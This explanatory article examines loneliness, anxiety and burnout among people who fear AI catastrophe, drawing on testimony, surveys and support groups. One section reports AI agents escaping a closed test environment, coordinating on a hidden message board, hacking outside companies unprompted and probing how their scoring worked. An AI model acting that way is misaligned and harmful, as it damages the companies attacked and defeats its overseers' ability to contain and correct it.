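# Feeling alone with AI risk: isolation, despair and burnout, and how communities respond

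## What people learn about AI risk, and the communities they find

Some people who become convinced that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity find that they can no longer talk to friends, family or a therapist about what worries them most. They describe loneliness, often with anxiety, despair or exhaustion. Most of the evidence on how this feels and how common it is comes from personal testimony and small surveys. The distress can be just as severe if the belief is wrong.

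### The argument, and the quarrel over its odds

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Roughly, the argument is that several companies are trying to build systems that outdo humans at most important tasks and are training them to pursue goals with determination, but nobody has a reliable way to make sure those goals match what people want. A slightly wrong goal is only a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that can out-plan its makers might resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can shut the system down. People might not get a second try, and time could be short. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition warning that, once AI automates AI research, progress might run "beyond our ability to understand or control the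 resulting systems" (quoted in Euronews' *AI company employees petition US government to facilitate industry slowdown*, 2026). Any company that slows down alone also expects its rivals to overtake it.

Informed people disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for over two decades, co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A statement on Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued for optimism in the *Wall Street Journal* and thinks the real danger lies in concentrating power in the name of safety. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of "fearmongering" to get rules that suit it. Others doubt a particular step in the argument, such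 as the claim that capable systems will have stubborn goals of their own. There are no earlier cases to calculate a frequency from, so every estimate is a judgement, and two careful people can read the same papers and reach very different numbers.

### From a web forum to the street

For years, mostly a small circle of people worried about AI risk. Many of them gathered on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes their efforts to gain influence as an "inside game" played mostly behind the scenes.

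The audience for warnings about AI risk grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on AI risk, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed. By April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to persuade the public that superhuman AI could end civilisation. Jeffrey Ladish, who launched the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided that the field had plenty of research but too few people explaining it. He appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and featured prominently in a documentary trailer that drew 5.8 million views on YouTube.

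KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that a walkout on October 20, 2026 brought protesters to the company's headquarters to demand a freeze on AI development. Its partners included the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, none of which was founded to work on AI. A month later, hundreds marched in London against the dangers of AI. Even there, one marcher, a 33-year-old who gave only the name Chris, told the reporter for Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* that he knew it all sounded crazy and like science fiction.

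People who oppose AI may do so for reasons other than the risk of extinction. On July 18 a conservative group called Humans First coordinated 142 protests against data centres in 42 American states, where local complaints were about electricity bills, noise and water. Someone who loses sleep over extinction could attend one of these protests and still find nobody to talk to about it.

### The Hugging Face incident

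A break-in sharpened the worry most in 2026. On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had carried it out. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an environment closed off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had told them to, and they were loose for several days before OpenAI noticed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic then checked its own models and found that several had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April.

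On August 26, OpenAI and two outside research firms each published findings on the AI attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had discovered a way to communicate on a shared message board and had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, some after reasoning that it lay outside their assigned task. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas early news stories said they were stealing the answers to the test.

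These findings have limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR judged that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report noted otherwise. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents for much of the reading. They described these agents as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

For people who already worried about AI, the incident felt like late vindication. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that until recently people had often dismissed misalignment as "science fiction". Misalignment means that an AI chooses actions its user does not intend. On Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in the older online circle, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalled critics who used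 to say that AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars of computing power. Companies later obtained those billions by ordinary means. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally".

Others were less alarmed by the same events. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected that controls in OpenAI's testing lab had simply failed, and Kahn and Forlini pointed out that "our model hacked a company on its own" is both an admission and a boast. The damage appears to have been limited. The incident is strong evidence that agents can escape their developers' controls and cooperate in ways nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require several further steps. It also gave worried people a news story they could use to start a conversation.

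### Newcomers, volunteers and paid workers

Who that person can start the conversation with depends a good deal on where they stand.

Newcomers are members of the public who have just encountered the argument about AI risk, perhaps through a video or a news story. They have no connection to the field through friends or work, so they have no one who can check the reasoning or tell them which parts are contested. The argument may also undermine their optimism about technology. PauseAI, a campaign group, describes many of its members as techno-optimists and gadget lovers, for whom the realisation "was a very difficult one to internalize".

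Volunteers in advocacy groups have found other people who share their worry and spend their evenings working with them, but this work brings its own strains. One volunteer, who works in IT automation, described doing advocacy for the first time in a comment on the LessWrong post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. The volunteer felt unsuited to it in temperament and skill, and found its measures of success vaguer than those of the day job, but still thought it was an effective way to contribute.

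The AI safety field employs researchers, policy staff and organisers to try to reduce severe risks from AI. They rarely need to explain the basics to a colleague, but they work on the thing they dread and depend on that work for their salary. Some are paid by a company that is building the AI systems they fear.

People move between these positions or hold two at once. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, is also an AI safety researcher working on a doctorate at Oxford.

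Newcomers looking for company will mostly come across the following groups. The descriptions draw on the groups' own pages, Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

- PauseAI is an international network of volunteer chapters that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold, to win a pause in frontier AI development.
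- PauseAI US is a separate American organisation under Holly Elmore that holds lawful protests and meets members of Congress.
- ControlAI is a nonprofit that drafts bills, runs media campaigns and lobbies lawmakers in Britain and the United States, and does not organise demonstrations.
- Torchbearer Community is a citizens' group that Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour launched in 2025 so that legislators would hear from ordinary people as well as experts.
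- Stop AI is a civil disobedience group that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024, after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI for wanting to break the law in protests; it professes nonviolence.

Newer groups include Evitable, which the Montreal professor David Krueger launched to inform and organise the public, and Humans in Control, which recruits across party lines.

All these groups have political aims, but some people also come for company. Alfour says he helped start Torchbearer because he wanted a community of people who shared his humanist values and "couldn't find any". UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes Stop AI as, in some ways, an effort to turn members' anxieties into collective action.

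### One man with many friends

Owen, an invented newcomer, is a surveyor who plays football on Thursdays, eats with his sister on Sundays and has a dozen friends he could ring tonight. In August he read about Hugging Face, then read much more, and he now thinks there is a fair chance that AI will kill everyone he knows. He has told two friends. One laughed, and the other asked whether he was getting enough sleep.

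Owen may well be lonely, though he is not socially isolated. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) defines social isolation as an objective lack of sufficient social connections, and Owen has plenty. In *Loneliness*, the psychologists Perlman and Peplau (1998) define loneliness as the discomfort people feel when their relationships are significantly deficient "in either quality or quantity". It depends on the gap between the relationships a person has and the ones that person needs or wants. In their model, loneliness usually sets in when either of these changes. Owen's friends haven't changed since July, but he now needs something different from them.

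Existential isolation, the feeling that nobody understands or shares one's worldview, fits Owen better than either emotional loneliness (no intimate attachment) or social loneliness (no adequate network), an older division that Perlman and Peplau take from the sociologist Robert Weiss. The feeling can be brief. *Existential isolation and well-being in justice-involved populations* gives the example of laughing at a film that no one else finds funny. Researchers suspect, but have not established, that people escape the feeling by matching their beliefs to those of the people around them, at some cost to their sense of self. Owen could do this by dropping the subject of AI risk, or by accepting without question the whole outlook of the first group that welcomes him.

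People can apparently feel this kind of loneliness without any other, though not often. *It's a feeling of complete disconnection* surveyed 225 adults online about the related idea of existential loneliness, a sense of deep disconnection from others. Of these, 83 percent had felt it, most of them along with other forms of loneliness, but 7 percent had felt only this one. The participants had signed up for a study of existential loneliness, so the shares are a poor guide to the general public, and the research was not about AI. WHO estimates that loneliness affects one person in six worldwide, so some lonely people who worry about AI would be lonely even if they had never heard of it.

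Owen also has anxiety. Illinois Extension's *Anxiety* quotes the American Psychological Association's definition, which describes an emotion with apprehension and bodily tension in which a person "anticipates impending danger, catastrophe, or misfortune". Anxiety is about the future and tends to last, whereas fear is a short response to a present threat. Owen fits the description when he is reading about message boards at two in the morning, and he would fit it even if his sister shared all his views. Anxiety is a disorder only when the worry is persistent and excessive and gets in the way of daily life.

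Despair is a separate state, which *Introducing the Bidimensional Model of Hope and its conceptual and methodological utilities* describes as badly wanting an outcome and believing it unattainable. Clinicians who work with the seriously ill add a sense of helplessness, as in *Hope and despair in cancer and other illnesses*. Helplessness matters most in despair about AI, which is the settled belief that nothing one does can change a terrible outcome. Two people can give the same odds of catastrophe even if only one of them is in despair. Owen is still drafting a letter to his MP, so he is not yet in despair.

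He is not burnt out either. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as the result of chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. Its signs are exhaustion, distance from or cynicism about the job, and reduced effectiveness. WHO does not class it as a medical condition and applies the word only to work, so a volunteer who hands out leaflets at weekends cannot strictly meet the definition, though a paid safety researcher can. But long strain in a cause can lead to the same exhaustion, detachment and sense of achieving nothing, and the wider use of the word, which covers activism as well as employment, fits these groups.

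Suppose Owen now joins a local chapter. Within a month he has six people to talk to and no longer feels lonely, but he may still be anxious because he hears about AI every day. By the following autumn, after a year of running stalls, he could be worn out and cynical even though the people around him understand him. He would then need a rest rather than the listener he needed in August.

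## What the isolation is like, and how common it is

Owen is fictional, but real people tell similar stories. In 2026 a woman who had discovered AI safety about a year earlier described trying to explain it to friends and family. Before that, she could ring a friend about a film, a promotion or someone's new baby without the call feeling worrying. Her explanations of AI safety sounded like a science-fiction film script, partly because she was repeating whatever paper or blog post she had read last. She saw her listeners' faces shift from interest to concern, then disbelief, then fear for her.

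So she softened her words. She changed the subject, or said something vague and true about AI that matched what people had already heard on television. The conversations stayed pleasant, and she felt guilty about them. She told herself she was preserving something, but later decided she had retreated into comfort and was adding to the problem.

She attributes her loneliness to living on "a different clock" from the people she loves, rather than to disagreement with them. An argument by the writer Holden Karnofsky had changed her sense of time. He argues that the world economy grew by less than about 1 percent a year for nearly all of recorded history, that the Industrial Revolution raised growth to several percent, and that AI could cause another jump by supplying new ideas without needing more people to think of them. She isn't sure how big the jump would be or when it would come, but someone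 who takes it seriously will struggle to discuss a summer on Martha's Vineyard the way they used to. She considers her friends' plans reasonable, and they respond to her warmly but don't recognize what she describes.

She also spends almost all her free time on AI papers, expert talks and policy news. Anyone who spent that long on a new subject would probably drift from old friends, so it is hard to tell how much of the distance comes from her belief and how much from the hours. Most of what she reads is by people who are already convinced, and she can't tell whether her feeling is an accurate response to the world or a distortion.

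### Malaria, COVID and AI

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack left another writer so shaken that he spent a weekend writing about how lonely the situation made him feel. He had felt this way twice before. The first time, he was 12 and had learned that people in other parts of the world were dying of diseases that cost little to prevent. A malaria net costs a few dollars, and around $5,000 in donations can avert a death. He pleaded with the guests at his bar mitzvah to give more. Teachers, friends and strangers on the train carried on as though none of it were true, which bewildered him because they were kind people. The second time was in March 2020, when he sat at a wedding in London listening to people's plans for the spring. He had extrapolated from COVID case counts and concluded that lockdown or overflowing hospitals were only weeks away, and he wondered whether he was being crazy.

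Now he watches Berkeley students start a new term, sits beside people in synagogue on a Friday night, and feels very alone. He argues that in all three cases the evidence was public, but most people looked to one another to decide how to react and saw nobody acting alarmed.

The comparison slightly favors the worry about AI, because he chose two earlier alarms that turned out to be justified, and people seldom write essays about false alarms. The earlier disputes also differed from the one about AI. The guests at the bar mitzvah presumably agreed that malaria kills and disagreed about what they owed to strangers. In March 2020, anyone could check the forecast within weeks. The question about AI may not be settled so quickly, and a person could feel this way for years without learning whether the fear was warranted.

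The earlier episodes eased when he saw other people respond to what had worried him. A few days after the wedding, the British government told almost everyone to stay at home, and the whole country was suddenly living in the world he had foreseen. Relief over the malaria deaths took a few years longer. It came at a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people have a duty to give to effective charities. For the first time, he saw an adult look at the same stakes and act accordingly. He felt hope and "a little less alone", though Singer hadn't listened to him or comforted him.

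### The worry about having the wrong reaction

A mother in the effective altruism community has collected the reactions of people she knows to the chance that AI will soon wipe out humanity. One friend compares living with this to crossing an extremely high glass bridge. Mostly he looks ahead and everything is normal, but sometimes he looks down and the vertigo overwhelms him. Another was depressed for a couple of months when AI progressed faster than they expected. Someone else finds ordinary decisions hard because they can no longer picture what raising a child will be like. A friend who expects disaster soon stays calm by deliberately thinking "we will win".

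Her own fear centres on her young son. She was hit hard when a friend's spouse was diagnosed with a condition that carried a 1 percent chance of death, yet she thought there was a more than 1 percent chance that humanity would not survive the arrival of very powerful AI. She is wary of dwelling on this because it could do lasting damage to her ability to work or enjoy life. To her surprise, she took comfort from a friend's remark that AI will on average lengthen her son's life, because it could add so many years if things go well.

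People in her circle also worry about having the wrong emotional reaction. There is no established way to respond to the possible end of the world, so showing strong feeling may sound extreme and showing little may sound callous. She suspects that a community so keen to do right by the world is especially prone to this worry, and she has to remind herself that her duty is to help improve the future, not to feel all its sadness. A person can therefore feel alone even among people who share the belief, if everyone else seems to be coping differently.

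The belief distresses some people more than others. A father who lectures on global catastrophes replied to her that he thinks about the danger to his two-year-old every day and that it doesn't bother him very much. His son had spent his first weeks in intensive care, with odds the father considered worse.

### Different complaints under one name

All these people might say they feel alone, but they would not all be asking for the same thing.

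Some people who talk about AI risk are not believed, because the listener thinks the claim is false or that the speaker has become unwell or joined something sinister. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. They told her that their clients struggle in particular with friends, family and strangers who take them for alarmists or cult members. Better evidence could in principle fix this. A listener who had never taken the idea seriously might do so after reading about 700 AI agents joining an attack.

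Not being understood is harder to fix with evidence. The woman with the different clock has friends who don't call her wrong, so more proof would not obviously help. She wants them to understand why her belief has changed how she sees everything else. This complaint is the starting point for the view that people need listeners with shared context, meaning enough background knowledge for a conversation about AI worries to help.

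The man from the bar mitzvah has a different grievance. He thinks people could read and understand the METR report this afternoon, then go on with their day. Sympathy from a friend who does nothing might even make this worse. Singer's talk helped because Singer was taking action.

Others haven't been rejected because they have never raised the subject. The mother says she avoids it mainly out of horror, because she doesn't want to think about it or upset anyone else. The newcomer kept quiet partly to keep her friendships comfortable. Both would have looked untroubled to the people around them.

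People who agree about the danger can also feel alone. The therapists told Rodriguez that some clients can no longer relate well to close friends who share their general worry but disagree with them about whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, or whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a company like OpenAI. When the stakes seem this high, a difference of opinion can feel like an accusation of helping to cause the catastrophe. The mother has heard from people who sympathise both with those who take AI risk seriously and with those who don't, and who feel that everyone else has a tribe.

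One person can have several of these complaints at once. The accounts establish that such experiences exist and show how they feel, but they can't show how common each one is. Articulate people wrote them for sympathetic readers. People who have decided never to mention the subject won't publish essays about it, and people who believe the argument but aren't distressed by it usually won't either.

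### The Greenberg survey

The most useful figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team. Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, a website that offers free psychological tools, and he discussed the results with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June. The team asked people who work on high-stakes problems to pick the psychological challenges they faced from a list. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. The median respondent picked six challenges.

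| Challenge | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, one's own or other people's | 22% |

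Fifty-two percent said that these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45 percent had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg said that very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Most of the respondents who reported anxiety were struggling but not clinically ill.

Burnout was twice as common as "depression or hopelessness", the item on the list closest to despair. Greenberg noted that "burnout" can mean lost motivation to one person and being too stressed to function to another, so the 59 percent figure can't be read as the share who would meet WHO's definition. The complaints at the top of the table would also be familiar in many demanding jobs, and some readers have pointed out that early-career academics report similar ones.

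Loneliness ranked well down the list of challenges. When the team also asked people to describe their challenges in their own words, only about 13 percent mentioned loneliness or relationship trouble. Greenberg concluded that it is usually not a person's biggest problem. Some drop is normal when people have no list to prompt them. Fear of death, for example, fell from 22 percent to about 9. The 32 percent is best read as the share who recognise loneliness in themselves when it is named, and the 13 percent as a rough guide to how many find it pressing enough to mention unprompted.

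### How much weight the 32 percent can bear

The figure combines feeling alone and having little company, which don't always occur together. Owen, who has a dozen friends, could tick "loneliness or isolation", and so could a researcher who works from a spare room and rarely sees anyone. It also groups people whose families disbelieve them with people who have fallen out with colleagues over timelines.

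The sample was small, approximately 80 people according to Rodriguez's summary of the episode. Even if the team had picked them at random, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 22 to 42 percent. But Clearer Thinking recruited them through an open invitation on a forum, asking for help with a survey about the psychological challenges of working on important problems. People who have had such challenges are more likely to respond, which would raise the numbers. Some of those who had the worst time may have stopped reading the forum, which would lower them. Self-selection probably inflated the results overall, but nobody knows by how much.

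The invitation covered climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological and nuclear safety as well as AI, and the percentages pool all of these. Someone who watches factory farm footage all day may well burn out or feel cut off from meat-eating relatives, and would count in the same total as an AI researcher.

The survey could record harm more easily than benefit. Rodriguez recalls a question about how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, answered on a scale that started at zero. A couple of respondents complained that they couldn't say it had made things better. One of them said hopelessness had been among their biggest problems until the work largely resolved it. Rodriguez remembers feeling a high herself when she first became convinced by these ideas. She felt she had learned something true and important that few people were taking seriously. The therapists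 she consulted said this was common, and that a chronic, low-grade sense of emergency can follow.

The survey is also a poor guide to how newcomers feel, because the team asked for people who worked on these problems or had done so in the past, and such people usually have colleagues who take the danger seriously. Someone who learned about AI risk from a video last month has no such colleagues and could easily be lonelier than the respondents, but nobody seems to have measured this. Location may matter too. One person who had returned to an ordinary job in Philadelphia thought that the San Francisco Bay Area had enough AI safety people to fill a sports league, but that elsewhere it was "crazymaking" even to think about the subject, with so little support or understanding nearby.

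The 32 percent is also not obviously high. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events, Personal Finances* (2026), 42 percent of adults said they felt lonely at least once a week, up from 33 percent in 2025, and 16 percent felt lonely every day. That poll covered loneliness of any kind, whereas Greenberg's respondents were picking out challenges in their work, so the comparison doesn't show that people in these fields are less lonely than everyone else. But Greenberg's survey can't support a claim that they are unusually lonely.

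### Worry about AI in the wider public

In June 2026, 52 percent of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. In 2021 the figures were 37 and 18 percent. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the share has barely changed since. Among young adults, concern has kept rising and excitement has fallen, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*.

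Concern is milder than distress, and people can be concerned about a technology they use every day. The American Psychiatric Association asked about anxiety, which is closer to distress. In April 2026, 53 percent of 2,201 adults were somewhat or very anxious about the impact of emerging technology, including AI, up from 44 percent a year earlier. More were anxious about current events and about paying their bills, at 62 percent each. Ayhan reports in *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!* that AI entered the top ten for the first time in a 2026 survey of Americans' fears.

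None of these figures measures the fear of extinction separately. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to AI, a parent who dislikes chatbots and a person who thinks everyone will die can all give a pollster the same answer. In KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), the therapy company Thriveworks reported that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI. The article links this anxiety to job security, privacy, climate change and existential dread under one heading. Thriveworks also has an interest in people seeking treatment for it.

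Many people fear that AI will weaken people's sense of purpose and their bonds with one another, which is a different fear from extinction or unemployment. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May poll by Elon University in which 64 percent agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The other 36 percent preferred the opposite statement, that AI would free people to find greater purpose. Because respondents chose between only these two statements, the 64 percent may include many who lean only slightly that way. In the same poll, 69 percent expected AI to weaken the bonds between people at least somewhat.

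The distinction matters for loneliness because fears about work are easy to share. Someone who is afraid of losing a job to AI can tell a sister or a doctor and expect to be understood straight away. Someone who is afraid of extinction has to explain the fear first, and the conversation often starts to go wrong at that point. If general anxiety about AI rises, that person could have more chances to talk about AI and still find nobody who shares the fear. All three dated polls took place before the Hugging Face incident became public in July, so they can't show whether it changed what people fear.

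Evidence from therapy is newer and more limited. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Coleman (2026) reported in October that therapists were seeing more people with anxiety about AI, but gave no count. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, had told the *New York Times* that such fears now came up regularly in her work, even among clients outside the technology industry, and that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread" and describes it as vertigo over whether a new advance will increase opportunities or threaten human thriving.

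"Existential" is ambiguous here because therapists often use it for worries about meaning, identity and one's place in the world rather than human survival. Thompson's clients may include some people who expect AI to kill them and many more who wonder what purpose they will have once a machine can do their work. Even a therapist who talks about AI every day could be surprised by the first client who says that humanity has ten years left.

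## The view that people need listeners who already understand

A coach who works with people in AI safety says that people outside the field tend to respond to a worried friend or client in one of two ways. Some ask questions, and the worried person spends twenty minutes explaining timelines, threat models (accounts of how an AI system might cause harm) and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want. Others immediately offer reassurance that somebody must have the problem under control. Either way, the worried person never gets to say how the worry feels.

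The coach set this out in a 2026 essay after hearing the complaint in several conversations. People were bothered that their friends knew too little to see what the trouble was, and cared much less whether those friends agreed with them. The coach argues that most therapy assumes a client can supply the background quickly. When a client describes a divorce, for example, the therapist soon understands the situation and can move on to how the client is coping. But a client frightened by the latest AI may feel obliged to explain why extra computing power matters and what an AI agent is before mentioning that they haven't slept. The coach calls this "epistemic asymmetry", meaning that the helper lacks the information needed to understand the problem.

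People who expect ridicule also find it harder to start talking. The coach cites Vice President JD Vance, who told an AI summit in Paris that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety", and Sam Altman, who mocked an Anthropic advertisement about AI risk.

The coach discloses a professional interest in the argument, having worked with this group, and acknowledges reasoning by analogy with climate scientists. Researchers describe some climate scientists as having something like pre-traumatic stress, which is distress about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Researchers first applied the idea to soldiers awaiting deployment. The coach knew of no study that had looked for it among people in AI safety, and wondered about having heard only from people who had already decided to talk to someone.

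The burden of explaining AI to a listener depends on how often a person has to do it. A single twenty-minute explanation takes up about 3 percent of a course of twelve one-hour sessions, which most clients could accept. Ramaiz (2026), in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, says it takes the first few sessions. Three sessions would be a quarter of the course and would cost the client $300 to $600, based on the typical price of $100 to $200 an hour for coaching or therapy given by Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit that runs online support groups. Still, the argument for listeners who already understand is stronger for friends than for therapists, because a therapist needs to learn the basics only once, while a worried person has to start again with each friend.

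### Bella's therapist

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety described six typical clients in a 2023 post. The descriptions illustrate what this therapist thinks is common, but they can't show how common it is.

Bella's case is closest to the coach's complaint. She is an anxious person who has learned that nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe, and she can't tell whether there is one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational. This makes her more anxious, and she concludes that even her therapist doesn't understand her. Chang studies the inner workings of AI models, lives far from the cities where the field gathers, and has a tattoo of a paperclip. When he explained his work at his aunt's birthday party, his family was only a bit curious. Francesca, a computer scientist, finds the arguments solid but sees that eminent colleagues are unconcerned, and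 wonders whether she is overreacting.

An informed listener would help the other three less. Alex quit his job at an anti-ageing startup because he thinks AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing anyway, and he isn't sure why he should floss. Dmitry, a student, worked on AI safety until he burned out. Ezra applied to several organisations and was rejected by all of them. Someone who knew the field could save all three some explaining, but Dmitry would still need rest and Ezra a job.

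One reader of Bella's story replied that public statements and opinion polls had by then made worry about AI respectable, and that a therapist who suspected paranoia on hearing it was simply "a very bad professional". A better therapist could know nothing about AI and still ask Bella what it is like not to know how long she has to live. In a separate discussion among effective altruists, someone who had talked to a few people about this concluded that coaches should understand the community's values when discussing careers, but that a therapist seemed to need only the willingness to listen and try to understand.

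### Weighing the evidence

A good therapist might still use the wrong technique. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking therapy that works on the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. In one standard exercise, the client identifies the thought behind a worry and lists the evidence for and against it. Spencer Greenberg, talking to 80,000 Hours, gave the example of a friend who hasn't texted back, where the underlying thought may be that the friend no longer likes you. People who go through the evidence often feel better and reach a more realistic view.

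The exercise suits people who have jumped to a conclusion. Someone who has been reading about AI risk for a year has already considered the evidence, probably at greater length than the therapist, and still thinks the problem is very bad. Greenberg calls the exercise "really unhelpful" for such a person. It also relies on the truth being fairly mild. If a counsellor took Owen, the invented surveyor, through the arguments and brought his estimate of catastrophe down from 30 percent to 5, Owen would still believe there was a one in twenty chance that everyone he knows would be killed.

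The exercise can still work on other thoughts. A parent who replied to the psychotherapist's post had learned about AI risk only after their second child was born. The parent couldn't stop feeling responsible for the children's future suffering, despite recognising that this was irrational. A therapist with no opinion about AI could help with that feeling.

A listener who knows the subject can also help people work out which catastrophes are less likely than they fear. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* calls for regular support to help people, especially newcomers, "anti-catastrophise". It argues that several threat models end in catastrophe only if many things go wrong, often against the usual incentives, yet they badly frighten people new to them. A therapist who has never heard of these threat models can't tell which ones they are. This seems a better argument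 for shared context than saving time, because the listener has to know enough to disagree.

It is less clear that a knowledgeable listener gives better reassurance. In A-CBT's *Expanding Access to CBT Training*, an exposure therapist describes patients who search the web, text their partners or scroll through forums late at night to settle a worry, and says these loops keep the anxiety going. If so, a well-informed friend who says "it'll probably be fine" could do more harm than an ignorant one, because more convincing comfort gives the person more reason to seek it again.

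### Circles and groups

Several people have tried to provide the missing listeners, and their methods differ a good deal.

The AI Feelings Circle is a free online meeting that a technical AI researcher named Linda set up for every second Saturday. Participants sign up with an email address and can use an alias. Each hour-long session has a theme and two rounds, in which a moderator gives each person a set time to speak without interruption. Participants may just listen, there is no debate, and sessions are not recorded. Between three and nine people have usually come. With nine, each turn would last about three minutes. The circle is also open to people who are enthusiastic about AI and requires no technical knowledge, so participants get attention more than shared context. There is no sign that it has met since October 2025.

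PauseAI hosted a video group on its Discord chat server for people struggling with the possibility of extinction. Ori Nagel, who had trained in peer support with a mental health association in San Francisco, ran it. The first meeting was about denial. The invitation compared experts' forecasts to a doctor's diagnosis of terminal cancer and proposed to take the experts "at their word". Participants were not to argue about timelines or who was right. The invitation is undated, and nothing suggests that the group still meets.

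Rethink Wellbeing's CBT Lab is much more structured, and it is still running. Applications for its winter 2026–27 cohort closed on October 5. The organisers put each participant in a group with four to six well-matched peers and a trained volunteer facilitator. Every week, participants read about a technique, practise it, and meet online for 90 minutes to work through it. Between meetings, they can ask questions in an online community. After eight weeks they practise on their own until a last session in week 12. The programme takes four to five hours a week, and a clinical psychologist supervises it. Grants cover the cost, but participants pay a $200 deposit, or less if they can't afford it, and get it back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and fill in the surveys. Participants share a commitment to doing good rather than a fear of AI, so someone working on AI could spend the eight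 weeks in a group with people who work on malaria.

### Directories and training for therapists

The Mental Health Navigator, built for effective altruists, lists therapists and coaches whom members of the community have recommended. Users can sort them by specialty, location, cost, availability and average rating, and read reviews. The site was still online in 2026. Reviews are a good way to find therapists whom clients like, but those may not be the ones who help most. One person in AI safety who had searched for a therapist didn't find the existing lists very useful.

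The Frontier Therapist Network, which the clinician Ramaiz announced in December 2026, aims to teach therapists about AI. Anyone can nominate a therapist they liked, anonymously if they prefer. Licensed clinicians will then take two free online classes, on January 2 and 9, and Ramaiz will publish a directory of those who finish. The network hopes to run a new group every month, focusing on California, New York and London. No therapist has taken the classes yet.

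Other fields have done something similar with different standards. JTSN's *Free therapist training program* teaches American therapists about the working culture of journalists and accepts only those with at least five years of relevant training and experience in treating trauma. The *Climate-Aware Therapist Directory* relies on therapists to attest to their own licence and good standing. It also expects them not to assume that a client is or isn't distressed about the climate. A directory of therapists for people who worry about AI could borrow that rule, since some of its users will want help with something else, such as a divorce.

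### Did the CBT Lab work?

Among these efforts, only the CBT Lab has substantial outcome data. *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) followed 218 participants from the 2023 to 2025 cohorts. Two co-authors, Sam Bernecker and Inga Grossmann, were on Rethink Wellbeing's original core team.

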